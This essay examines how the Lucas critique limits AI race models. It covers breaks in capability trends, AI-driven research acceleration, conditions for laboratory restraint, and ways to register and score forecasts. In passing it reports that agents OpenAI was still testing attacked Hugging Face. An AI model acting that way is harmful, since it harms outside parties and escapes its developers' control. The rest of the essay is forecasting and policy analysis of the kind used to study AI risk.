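A regulator who consults a race model usually wants to change the race. Any record of how laboratories have responded to one another predates the regulator's new rule, which may change how they respond. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique.

Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, criticised the way economists used large statistical models of the economy to compare policies. His argument runs as follows:

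1. What people do depends on what they expect.
2. What they expect depends on the rules they think policymakers follow.
3. A new policy changes those rules.
4. Responses fitted to data from the old policy can therefore mislead about the new one, however well they fit.

Lucas agreed that econometric models forecast the next few quarters well. Forecasters kept correcting them for recent errors, which works while behaviour drifts slowly. But he argued that this success was no evidence that the models could predict the effects of a different policy. The same applies to a race model that correctly predicts the next few releases.

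One of his examples is a tax credit for companies that buy machinery. Earlier researchers had estimated its effect as if companies expected every credit to be permanent. Governments use such credits to fight recessions, so companies expect them to end and buy early. Let q be the chance that a credit which is off this year will be on next year, and p the chance that one which is on will stay on. With a cost of capital r and a depreciation rate δ, switching the credit on has a larger effect than the permanent-credit method implies, by a factor of

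[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] / (r + δ)

Lucas used 14 percent for r and 15 percent for δ. If the credit is off for five years on average and then on for one, q is 0.2, p is 0, and the factor is about 4.5. If the credit constantly returns but never lasts, the factor is about 7.

### A rule that changes the response

Suppose a laboratory chooses the effort x that maximises (1 + y)x − cx²/2, where y is its rival's effort and c is how costly the laboratory expects effort to be. Its best effort is then (1 + y)/c. While c is 2, a researcher will find that the laboratory cuts its effort by half a point for each point its rival cuts. If the rival's effort is 1, the laboratory's is also 1.

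A regulator now limits the rival to 0.5, and the researcher predicts that the laboratory's effort will fall to 1.5/2 = 0.75. But the laboratory takes the limit as a sign that it will be regulated next. Work on a system it may not be allowed to release is worth less, so c rises to 4 and effort falls to 1.5/4 = 0.375. Effort has fallen by 62.5 percent, not the predicted 25 percent. More of the old data would not have improved the prediction, because c was 2 throughout.

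Expectations can also raise effort, because a laboratory that expects strict limits next year may hurry to finish before they arrive. If that has the same effect as lowering c to 1.2, its effort rises to 1.25 even though its rival has slowed down. Any c below 1.5 would reverse the predicted direction of change.

Modellers often leave out people's reactions to new conditions. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), a study of how AI affects wages and wealth, the agents follow fixed rules, so nobody acts early to avoid a tax announced in advance. The model does let the foreign owner of AI income choose where to book it, and this mattered so much that the modellers had to add a rule against avoidance. An AI laboratory might similarly move its training to another country.

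### The break in 2024

AI progress has already departed sharply from its earlier trend. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

A model fitted to the earlier trend would have forecast scores 7 points too low after one year and 14 after two. Starting from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 130 points in June 2024, the old rate gives 150 points in December 2026. GPT-5 reached that score 16 months earlier, in August 2025. In a race model with an invented finish line of 200 points, the race would end in early 2033 at the old rate and early 2029 at the new one. The modeller would also have been slow to notice the error, because the gap between forecast and reality would have taken about five months to reach 3 points, roughly the margin of error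 for a single model's score.

The size and date of the break are uncertain. Epoch AI extended the index back to December 2021 but warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, so the rate of 8 points a year is uncertain too. In a later analysis, Epoch AI dates the start of the faster trend to September 2024, with the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem before answering). Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that its method looks for a single break, while real accelerations may be more gradual. The forum post *General capability* objects that the choice of benchmarks depends partly on the models available, and mentions the 2024 acceleration as an example.

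There is better evidence that some change took place. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* fitted several curves to part of the data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the rest. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the four measures, where two separate straight lines predicted best. These three are not fully independent, since they cover many of the same AI models.

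This break roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and the growing use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. No new policy caused it. Lucas mentions in a footnote that technology can shift an economic model's parameters even if expectations do not. Studying what laboratories expected from governments would therefore not have prevented the forecasting error.

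A race model can get the speed of progress wrong and still describe behaviour correctly. Laboratories might cut testing when a rival catches up, regardless of whether the frontier rises by 8 or 15 points a year. But leads also became much shorter from early 2024, so a modeller should check that behaviour has stayed the same instead of assuming it.

### AI that does AI research

The next break could come from AI that speeds up its own development. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI says people remain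 central to the work.

These are a company's measurements of its own product, and completing tasks is not the same as speeding up research. If agents did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go only twice as fast.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the overall effect at Anthropic in a November 2026 report. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) summarises the report. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI doing research probably explained most of the increase.

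Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence METR considered most informative, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German version of METR's summary. Globaia reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between capabilities and safety. That check would have helped race modellers, since Gan's model has to assume such a division.

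Fudenberg and Koh set the firms' top speed, s, to 1 in their model, but this is the parameter that would change under new conditions. The safety threshold advances at speed g, and a firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. If the hazard λ is the same at any distance above the threshold, their results imply that firms that start level at the threshold can keep to a safe pace permanently only if λ is at least (s − g)(α − β), and that all-out racing is an equilibrium only if λ is at most (s − g)α.

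The table uses illustrative values of α = 2, β = 1 and λ = 0.7, with a discount rate of 3.

| | s | g | Restraint needs λ of at least | Racing needs λ of at most | Possible outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Restraint or racing |
| Capability research twice as fast | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | Racing |
| Safety research also twice as fast | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Racing |

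Restraint that two firms could sustain at the starting point would break down in the other two cases. In the last row, it breaks down even though safety research keeps up with capability research. Racing raises profits twice as fast as it did at the starting point, while the hazard per unit of time is unchanged, so the firms are more tempted to race. The hazard would have to rise to at least 1 for restraint to last. A modeller who had watched the firms hold back for years could easily fail to foresee the breakdown.

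### Hidden models, state control and a decisive prize

Laboratories may also keep their best models private for longer. Mowshowitz writes that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Including more of Anthropic's unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times.

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, L is the delay between building an AI model and releasing it. With the table's starting values, their formula allows lasting restraint only if L is at most 0.20 time units. If the hazard is 0.9 instead of 0.7, the limit is 0.61. Nobody has measured the hazard, so a regulator who learned exactly how long laboratories keep models private would still not know whether the delay was too long. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that an AI model creates no danger before its release,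 but agents that OpenAI was still testing attacked Hugging Face.

Governments have become more involved in releases. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported in July 2026 that the US government had cleared OpenAI to release GPT-5.6. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #188*, the White House accord in September allowed laboratories to meet and agree on safety standards. His *AI #197* describes another essay in which Amodei set out five elements that AI legislation should include. Some laboratories may therefore expect regulation, and if they do, their recent behaviour already reflects part of its effect.

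Full state control could raise enmity, e, in *Racing to the Precipice*, because a government might mind a foreign victory much more than a company minds losing to another company. In the earlier invented example, e was 0.5, and a leader 0.3 ahead completed 60 percent of its safety tests. If a government took over and e rose to 1, the leader would complete only 30 percent, and the model's probability of disaster would rise from 40 to 70 percent. But the government might also merge its country's laboratories, and in Gan's model laboratories do much less capability research when they have fewer competitors. So we can't be sure whether state control would increase or reduce the danger.

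Laboratories could also come to believe that the next system would settle the race. In Gan's model, that belief would raise the contest sensitivity κ, the prize share π, or both, even if the true prize stayed the same. If π rose from 0.5 to 0.9, the racing condition would change as much as if κ rose from 0.075 to 0.135, and laboratories would put more than 75 percent of their compute into capability research.

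### Estimating preferences and technology

Lucas's remedy was to use a theory of how people make decisions to estimate how their behaviour depends on the rules. When a new policy arrives, what people want and what technology allows should change less than how people respond. In the worked example, the researcher would study what determines c, including expected regulation, instead of assuming that the old response will continue.

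The remedy works only if people understand the new rule. Lucas argued that if a government acts case by case, people learn what it is doing only gradually, and outsiders cannot predict how they will respond. Even the 1962 tax credit was hard to assess because it was new. Lucas concluded that policymakers who want to forecast citizens' responses "must take the latter into their confidence". By this reasoning, a regulator who publishes a testing rule and the conditions that trigger it can forecast the response better than one who negotiates each release in private.

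Economists have found the remedy difficult to apply. *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?* (Estrella and Fuhrer, 1999) compared equations for US inflation and output that include expectations about the future with equations that use only past values. The backward-looking equations explained 81 percent of the variation in inflation and 90 percent in output, while the forward-looking ones explained essentially none. Some forward-looking models also appeared less stable when policy changed. The theory behind them may have misdescribed what people wanted or how they formed expectations.

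Hurtado's *DSGE models and the Lucas critique* tests a modern model built from the decisions of households and firms. Most of the model's parameters drifted, including some supposedly structural ones, such as capital's share in production. After the expansionary monetary policy of the early 1970s, the model would have behaved much like the older statistical equations that Lucas criticised.

Modellers of the AI race can estimate how much compute a training run needs, or how much time AI agents save on a research task. The preferences of the main decision-makers are much harder to estimate, because these people are few and have reasons to misstate their motives.

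### Testing whether past responses survived a change

A modeller can also look for a past change in policy and check whether people's responses stayed the same. Engle, Hendry and Richard formally defined this property, which they called super exogeneity, in *Exogeneity* (1983). For example, to learn how a laboratory responds to its rival's effort, a modeller could first show that a new rule changed the rival's behaviour, then estimate the laboratory's response before and after the rule. If the response is the same, the modeller has some reason to rely on it under other rules.

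Estrella and Fuhrer's study illustrates the first step. They fitted an equation for the Federal Reserve's interest rate to data up to the third quarter of 1979, just before the bank changed its procedures. When they applied it to later years, the equation's typical error rose from 0.77 to 1.85 percentage points. This suggests that policy really had changed.

These tests have often failed to find the effect Lucas predicted. Ericsson and Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, collected every article that a large citation index listed as citing his paper and found virtually no evidence for the critique. Their own example, the demand for money in Britain, was evidence against it. Estrella and Fuhrer suggest that a fitted response might still hold after a policy change because the change was too small to matter or because people form expectations from habit.

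However, the tests can miss a real effect. Lindé (2001), in *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, simulated an economy in which the critique mattered and found that the super-exogeneity test could not detect it in small samples. Common tests also assume that random shocks to the economy are equally large before and after the policy change, but the US economy became much steadier in the 1980s. When Lubik and Surico (2006) allowed for this in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, they found that the critique did matter for the change in American monetary policy in the early 1980s.

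The economic evidence therefore doesn't justify assuming that every fitted response will change under new conditions. It also gives race modellers little reason to trust a test that finds no change, because they have even fewer observations than economists do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that before a new rule laboratories shortened their testing after 60 percent of rival releases, and that under the rule they did so after 40 percent. A researcher would need nearly 100 releases from each period to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level.

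Other events can also confuse the comparison. OpenAI reports that the time its researchers spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, and that growth picked up after its response to the attack on Hugging Face. This is a reason not to hold safety effort fixed, as Gan does with the share of compute. But a researcher testing a rule introduced that summer would have trouble separating its effect from that of the attack.

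Even if a model convincingly passes a stability test, the result covers only the kind of change that has already happened. Estrella and Fuhrer warn that stability across past policy changes does not ensure stability across new ones. Laboratories that behaved the same way before and after a disclosure rule might behave quite differently after a government takeover.

### Small changes and predictions of direction

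Fitted responses may be good enough when a policy changes little. *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026) cites Leeper and Zha's argument that people may take a long time to notice a modest intervention and so keep responding as before. If the limit on the rival in the worked example raised c only from 2 to 2.1, the laboratory's effort would be 0.71 instead of the predicted 0.75.

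Lucas thought it unsafe to assume that people adjust slowly to a new policy, because they can respond as soon as it is announced. An AI laboratory is also likely to notice any rule that applies to it. But if the rule adds a week of testing and the laboratory doesn't expect stricter rules to follow, its other behaviour may hardly change. A six-month delay is much less likely to have so little effect.

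A more cautious modeller could predict only the direction of a response. In the tax example, the earlier researchers were right that the credit would increase investment, even though by Lucas's calculation their method could understate the effect by a factor of 4.5. Fudenberg and Koh show that faster safety research, a higher hazard and more patient firms can each make restraint easier to sustain but never harder. These results do not require a precise value for the hazard, but they depend on the model's other assumptions, such as that the hazard never rises faster as capability moves further above the threshold.

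This reply is the easiest to apply to AI, but it doesn't always work. In the worked example, the laboratory speeds up instead of slowing down if c falls below 1.5. In Gan's model, rivals may speed up or slow down when one laboratory shows moderate restraint, depending on the size of the prize. A modeller should therefore check whether a predicted direction holds under plausible changes in expectations and the other parameters.

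Many decisions also depend on the size of an effect. A regulator considering whether to require six more months of testing needs to know how likely a careless rival is to overtake, not just that the requirement would make overtaking more likely.

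## Registering predictions in advance and scoring them

Publishing predictions before the events prevents modellers from adjusting them to fit what happened, a risk that no backtest fully removes. Fernández Domingos and Han published two predictions before their experiment with volunteers, so readers could see that both failed. Race modellers could do the same for real laboratories by registering each prediction, which means storing it in a dated public record that nobody can edit, and scoring it once the outcome is known.

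### What a registration has to fix

A registration must identify the exact version of the model, because the score can depend on which version is used. *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario describing how AI might come to automate its own development by 2027, came with a graph predicting the length of coding tasks that AI could complete, but the graph contained an error. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project's review of its own scenario, found that AI had progressed 66 percent as fast as the line on the graph, but 104 percent as fast as a central forecast from the underlying model.

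The parameters matter just as much. Gan's model has two equally good fits that give opposite predictions about how rivals respond to moderate restraint, so anyone registering a prediction from it has to state which fit they use, or how much weight they give each one.

A forecast question needs exact wording, a closing date and a named data source, including its version. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people had forecast AI progress during 2025. After the review appeared, the final score on OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, changed from 66.3 to 72.6 percent. Most of the benchmark's tasks had also changed during the year, so the forecasts and the final score were for different versions of the test.

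Finally, the modeller should register the probability the model implies separately from any personal forecast, so that the model isn't credited for the modeller's own judgment. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, expected a superhuman coder in 2030, while the model behind the scenario gave December 2028. In the AI Futures Project's August 2026 update, he wrote that his own date now looked more accurate.

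To get a probability from the model, the modeller can run it with many parameter sets. If a rival slows down in 620 of 1,000 equally plausible sets, the model implies a 62 percent chance that the rival will slow down. A model with only one parameter set usually gives a yes or no, so the modeller must also say in advance how far real measurements are likely to differ from its output.

### Two ways to score a probability

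The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score used here is −ln(p), where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better for both.

Suppose two race models give different probabilities that a rival will match a laboratory's pause, and the true probability is 70 percent.

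| Score and forecast | Rival matches the pause | Rival does not | Average at a true 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier, 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.210 |
| Brier, 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.220 |
| Logarithmic, 70% | 0.357 | 1.204 | 0.611 |
| Logarithmic, 60% | 0.511 | 0.916 | 0.632 |

The worse model scores better whenever the rival does not match the pause, but under both rules the model with the true probability scores better on average. Forecasters therefore get their best expected score by stating what they believe.

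The rules differ most when a forecaster is confident and wrong. A forecast of 99 percent for something that doesn't happen receives a penalty of 0.98 under the Brier score and 4.6 under the logarithmic score. At 100 percent, the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite. This is a serious problem for race models, because many of them give nearly certain answers. The extended SAFE/UNSAFE model predicted 2 percent Unsafe play at the highest risk, but people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. Its average logarithmic penalty per choice would be about 2.2, compared with 0.69 for someone who always forecast 50 percent.

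A modeller could avoid such penalties by adding noise to the model's predictions. That is reasonable if the modeller registers the amount of noise along with the predictions. If the modeller chooses it afterwards, it is one more parameter fitted to the data.

### How many questions it takes

The difference between two models' total logarithmic scores is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed outcomes are under one model than under the other. If the two models seemed equally plausible at first, a likelihood ratio of 20 raises the probability of the better-scoring one to about 95 percent.

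In the example, each question adds on average

0.7 ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.4) = 0.0216

Since ln 20 is about 3.0, reaching a ratio of 20 takes 3.0/0.0216, or about 140, independent questions. Even then, the worse model has a more than one in ten chance of being ahead. A modeller who wants an 80 percent chance of reaching that ratio needs about 270 questions.

Models that disagree more sharply can be told apart with far fewer questions. If one model predicts that rivals slow down after 80 percent of pauses, another predicts 40 percent, and the first is right, nine independent questions are enough on average. But laboratories have publicly shown restraint in only about two separate episodes in five years. At that rate, nine questions would take more than 22 years and 140 would take 350.

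Asking more questions about each episode adds limited information when the answers within an episode are correlated. Suppose a modeller asks ten questions about each of 14 episodes, and the answers within an episode have a correlation of 0.5. The 140 questions then provide about as much information as 25 independent ones. A few questions on which the models' predictions differ widely are therefore more useful than a long list on which they nearly match.

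### The record of AI 2027

The most closely watched AI predictions are those in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project calculated a pace for each numerical prediction, with 100 percent meaning that progress was as fast as in the scenario. Early in 2026 it estimated the overall pace for 2025 at about 65 percent.

That figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. When the group averaged within categories such as compute or revenue and then combined the categories, it got between 58 and 66 percent. When it weighted every prediction equally, the mean was 75 percent and the median 84. Equal weighting raises the result because seven of the 15 predictions were about compute, which was mostly on pace. In a hypothetical case where seven compute predictions scored 100 percent and four other categories each had two predictions scoring 50 percent, the average over predictions would be 73 percent and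 the average over categories would be 60.

The group prefers categories because it considers compute less central to its forecast than what AI can do with it. That is a sensible reason, but the group gave it after it had the results. If it had registered its predictions, it would have stated the weights in advance.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project put the pace at 70 to 90 percent, depending on the metrics and the averaging, and used about 75 percent for its forecasts. The increase does not by itself show that AI sped up, because the group had removed older predictions, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. *AI 2027* had predicted that the best score on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72 to 85 percent by then, but it reached only 74.5 percent.

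Such choices affect the forecast. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the scenario's authors, calculates that an AI that can replace a company's human programmers would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75 percent and in early 2028 at 60 percent.

*AI 2027* also made a few predictions about the race itself, and these were less accurate. It put competitors three to nine months behind the leading company, but the AI Futures Project found a lead of zero to two months among the top American companies. A reader replied that it no longer made sense to speak of a single leader, because the companies are ahead in different areas, and asked which company the group thought was in front. The objection is fair because, without a named measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), graders could disagree about the size of the lead and who holds it.

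The scenario also had China's government combine its AI projects in mid-2026 and prioritize acquiring compute. The AI Futures Project counts this as a miss, though it says its members are not experts on China.

### Other forecasting records

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that open models would fade and that secret algorithms would give the United States a durable advantage. A scorecard from June 2026 grades eight of the essay's claims and marks only this one as wrong, because the best open models were about three to six months behind the leaders. It marks three others as on track, two as open and two as too early to grade.

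One critic agreed that the prediction was wrong but not that it was clearly wrong, since open models were still well behind and investors were paying a great deal for companies with closed ones. The scorecard's author acknowledged that the essay is right if it meant only that the very best models would stay closed. But the essay's advice to guard model weights like state secrets depends on the broader claim that rivals will not soon have something nearly as good.

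The dispute is about how far open models lag and whether that lag gives the United States a lasting advantage. A prediction such as "The best open-weight model will be more than 12 months behind on 1 June 2026" would have settled the first question. The scorecard does include a condition for reopening its verdict, a gap of more than about 18 months for two generations of models in a row, so the next round of the dispute should be easier to settle.

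The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, has a longer record. It has graded 69 of its forecasts since 2018, counting 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. Most of the misses had the right direction but were too early. In 2023, for example, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model. It marked this as a miss a year later, but the prediction has since come true.

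The State of AI Report got 33 of its 69 forecasts right, or 48 percent. It correctly argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of its forecasts are about unusual events. But the forecasts have no probabilities attached, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. A 48 percent hit rate is excellent if the typical event had a 20 percent chance of happening, but poor if it had a 70 percent chance.

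The 2025 survey asked for some probabilities. The median forecaster gave a 60 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' cybersecurity risk from low to medium, a 65 percent chance of the same change for model autonomy, and a 30 percent chance of a rise from medium to high for the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three happened. The average Brier score for these forecasts is (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.49)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by always answering 50 percent. Three questions about one company's ratings are far too few to show that the forecasters lacked skill.

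The forecasters predicted benchmark scores better than revenue. Their median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40 percent, and the result was 40.7 percent. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Forecasters could also give ranges they thought had an 80 percent chance of containing the result. On the benchmark questions, between 70 and 87 percent of these ranges contained the result, compared with 58 percent for revenue.

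The survey also shows how hard it is to tell from forecasting scores which of two views of the future is more accurate. Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030 with people who expected this later. The second group scored slightly better on the five benchmark questions, but a difference that small could easily arise by chance (p = 0.39). Having hundreds of forecasters does not make up for having only five outcomes to score. The questions may also have been the wrong ones, because someone can expect rapid progress on benchmarks and still think that benchmarks are a poor guide to whether machines can replace workers.

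### Few questions about rivals

None of these records scores a race model, and few of the graded predictions are about how competitors behave.

| Record | Graded predictions | Those about competitors |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | 15 numerical ones for 2025, and many descriptive ones | Lead among US companies (miss); China's lag (hit); China's government unites its projects (miss) |
| *Situational Awareness* | 8 | Open models fade (wrong); US government launches its own AI project (open) |
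| State of AI Report | 69 | 4 on geopolitics up to 2024: 1 hit, 1 partial, 2 misses |
| 2025 survey | 11 questions, 1 of them void | None |

Even these mostly predict competitors' relative positions rather than what one will do after another slows down. A good record of predicting benchmarks and revenue is therefore little reason to trust the same forecasters, or a race model built on their scenario, to predict how rivals will respond.

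Race models could supply the missing questions. The ones below are drafts, and each would still need a probability from its model.

| Model | Question | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | In 2027, will laboratories more than 3 ECI points ahead give outside testers more time before a release than other laboratories do? | Yes, because a wider lead allows more caution |
| Han and colleagues | If a laboratory releases a leading model without a safety report it had promised, will a rival do the same within 90 days? | More likely if the first laboratory gains customers |
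| Fudenberg and Koh | If a laboratory reveals that it kept its best model private for over six months, will a rival that was holding back return to full speed within 60 days? | More likely than after a shorter delay |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | If another developer comes within 3 ECI points of the frontier, will safety's share of the established laboratories' resources be lower a year later? | Yes, whereas Gan holds this share fixed |

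Each question uses something observable to stand in for a variable in the model, and it may be a poor measure of that variable. For example, outside testing is only one part of the safety level in *Racing to the Precipice*. If the answer to the first question is no, a defender of the model could say that laboratories with long leads did more testing in private. The registration should state whether that answer would count against the model.

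### The White House accord as a test

Gan's claim that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence will not slow the race is suitable for registration. Six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan argues that every laboratory gains as much as before from going faster, because the accord leaves each free to choose how much compute to use for capability research.

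A prediction about whether that research share falls would be hard to score, because outsiders do not know the share and the accord does not require companies to publish their audits. The accord also does not set up a common auditor or a single testing method, as Kumari notes in *US AI accord*, so results from different companies may not be comparable. A modeller would have to use a public measure instead, by asking, for example, "Will the best ECI score on 29 September 2027 be at least 10 points higher than a year earlier, on the same benchmarks?" The AI Futures Project puts the current trend at 15 points a year.

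A yes would only weakly support Gan's model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model gives a 90 percent chance of a yes and a rival model, in which audits do slow laboratories down, gives 60 percent. If the two were equally plausible beforehand, a yes would raise the probability of Gan's model from 50 percent to only 60 percent, while a no would lower it to 20 percent. Anyone who thinks voluntary agreements are usually ineffective would also predict a yes, without needing a model of prizes or shared danger.

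A "no" could also have other causes. For example, Anthropic, a signatory, delayed training its next flagship model after the accord, but it attributes the delay to its own safety standard. UA.News reports that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees into safety, security and related work. If the question were only whether any signatory would slow down, the delay would count against Gan, even if the accord did not cause it.

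New rules could also interfere with the question about the accord. A new federal task force, announced on 4 October, must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days (Crowell & Moring, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses principles for legislation that include a speed limit. If Congress passed a speed limit, the question should become void. The new law would be a better test of Gan's model, because the model predicts a very large slowdown when a rule on research shares binds every laboratory.

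The model also makes a more distinctive prediction. Gan calculates that if every laboratory raised safety research from 5 to 10 percent of its compute, racing laboratories would also raise capability research, from 50 to about 59 percent, because better safety makes speed less dangerous. They would cut the compute that serves customers from 45 to 31 percent. Many people would expect safety to take compute away from capability research instead, so a correct prediction would be hard to explain as a lucky guess. A failure could be explained by the model's omission of customer revenue, which gives real laboratories a reason not to cut that compute. The prediction can be scored only if laboratories, or evaluators working inside them, publish how the compute is divided.

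### Grading one's own forecasts

The AI Futures Project and the State of AI Report both grade their own forecasts. They publish their reasons, so others can dispute the grades, and both have recorded embarrassing misses. But the grades still depend heavily on judgment. The State of AI Report recorded two hits, five partial hits and three misses for its 2025 forecasts, which is a score of 20 percent if partial hits count as misses and 70 percent if they count as hits.

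Scorers have similar freedom when a prediction doesn't specify how close the result must be. *AI 2027* predicted that China's best models would be about six months behind. In one version of a post, the AI Futures Project called this basically right and cited a gap of about seven months. Another version cites four months and reaches the same verdict. Both figures may be close enough, but nobody had set a tolerance beforehand.

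The simplest remedy is for the modeller to register the acceptable range and name an outside judge to decide each question. The judge should see the question and the data but not the model's forecast. Two judges would be better, because the share of questions they disagree on shows how clearly the questions were worded.

### Conditions that never come about

Many of the best questions about rivals are conditional, and nobody can score a conditional forecast if its condition does not occur. If only one condition in five occurs, a modeller who needs 140 resolved questions has to write 700.

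ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* discusses a good example of predictions that could be registered. Suppose American laboratories start holding new models back for an extra six months. If Chinese developers carry on at the same rate, their public lag, which ChinaTalk puts at six to seven months, should almost disappear. ChinaTalk argues that the lag may change little, because Chinese developers would have to wait longer for new American models to learn from. The two predictions are far enough apart that a single delay would be informative, but without one the disagreement will remain.

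A question can also become void because an institution changes. The 2025 survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion, and OpenAI then removed the category.

Some conditions make a forecast hard to prove wrong. The AI Futures Project now says that its dates assume AI development moves as fast as is technically feasible. This separates the technical forecast from guesses about politics, which helps readers who want to know what would happen without a slowdown. But Anthropic's delay arguably breaks the condition already. If a milestone arrives late, the group can point to the slowdown, so only an early arrival would clearly count against the forecast. Critics could score a second forecast that didn't depend on the condition.

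Even when a forecast's condition occurs, the forecast can come true for the wrong reason. Rivals may be reacting to a shared incident, as they may have been in August 2026.

### Forecasts that change behaviour

Competitors in an AI race may read forecasts about it and act on them. In July 2026 the group behind *AI 2027* proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The same month, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development, citing the possibility that AI research would soon be automated. If such appeals succeed, predictions of rapid automation will look wrong partly because people believed them.

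A prediction can also help bring about the outcome it describes. If a respected race model predicts that rivals will ignore a pause, a laboratory that was considering one may decide against it. The prediction about the rivals is then never tested, and the race continues as the model predicted. A scorer who looked only at the speed of the race would count this as a success, even if the rivals would have slowed down in response to a pause.

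A modeller can guard against both effects by sealing the forecast, which means publishing only a hash of the file at first and releasing the file itself after the question closes. A hash is a short code calculated from the file, and it would change if anyone altered the text. Competitors cannot react to a forecast they have not seen, but regulators cannot use it either. A modeller who wants to advise governments and also test the model might therefore seal the forecasts about individual laboratories and publish the rest.

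## How much passed tests can say about a race that has not happened

Suppose a government regulating an AI race can rely on audits, as the White House accord does, or can also cap the share of compute that any laboratory may put into capability research. The government fears that without a cap the laboratories will end the race in a sprint, which would add 30 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe. A cap would prevent the sprint but delay useful products, which the government considers as bad as a 9-point increase in that risk. The cap is therefore the better choice if the chance of a sprint without a cap is above 9/30, or 30 percent.

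The government has a race model that estimates the chance of a final sprint. The model has reproduced several patterns in the laboratories' behaviour and predicted better than a naive rule in a backtest, but nobody has ever seen a final sprint.

### The argument from missing instances

A sceptic could tell the government to ignore the model, for these reasons:

1. A model should inform decisions only if someone has validated it.
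2. Validating a model requires instances of what it predicts.
3. No AI race has finished, so there are no such instances.
4. Race models should therefore not inform decisions.

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) makes a similar argument about estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster can justify a probability by counting similar past events, deriving it from a reliable theory, or pointing to a good forecasting record. The paper argues that none of these works for extinction, because no past event is similar enough, no theory covers technological progress and governance, and skill at forecasting elections may not carry over to something so different. In a 2022 tournament, the median AI expert put this risk at 3 percent by 2100, while the median forecaster with a strong record put it at 0.38 percent.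 The same objections apply to a race model's probability of disaster.

A model can sometimes be validated without observed instances of what it predicts. Engineers often have to predict things that nobody has observed, and *Validating Predictions of Unobserved Quantities* (Oliver, Terejanu and colleagues, 2014) explains when they can justify doing so. The models it considers combine a highly reliable theory, such as the conservation of energy, with less reliable parts called embedded models. For a flowing liquid, one embedded model describes how strongly the liquid resists flow. Engineers can measure this resistance in a simple instrument and use the result to predict the flow through a machine that nobody has built.

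The method requires a theory that is not in doubt in the new situation. Engineers must use each embedded model only within the range where they have tested it. They must also attach the uncertainty to the part that causes it, so that an error found in the simple experiment carries through to the final prediction.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept a similar exception for asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Physics and data from nuclear tests help show how large an impact would have to be to cause a global catastrophe.

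Race modellers can test some parts separately too. Fernández Domingos and Han tested one by measuring how volunteers responded to a rival's unsafe choice. But a forecast of the final sprint uses that part far outside its tested range, because nobody has observed laboratories that believe the prize is only months away. The hazard has not been tested over any range. So the sceptic is right about the end of the race, but the reason is that race models lack a reliable theory and well-tested parts, not simply that no race has finished.

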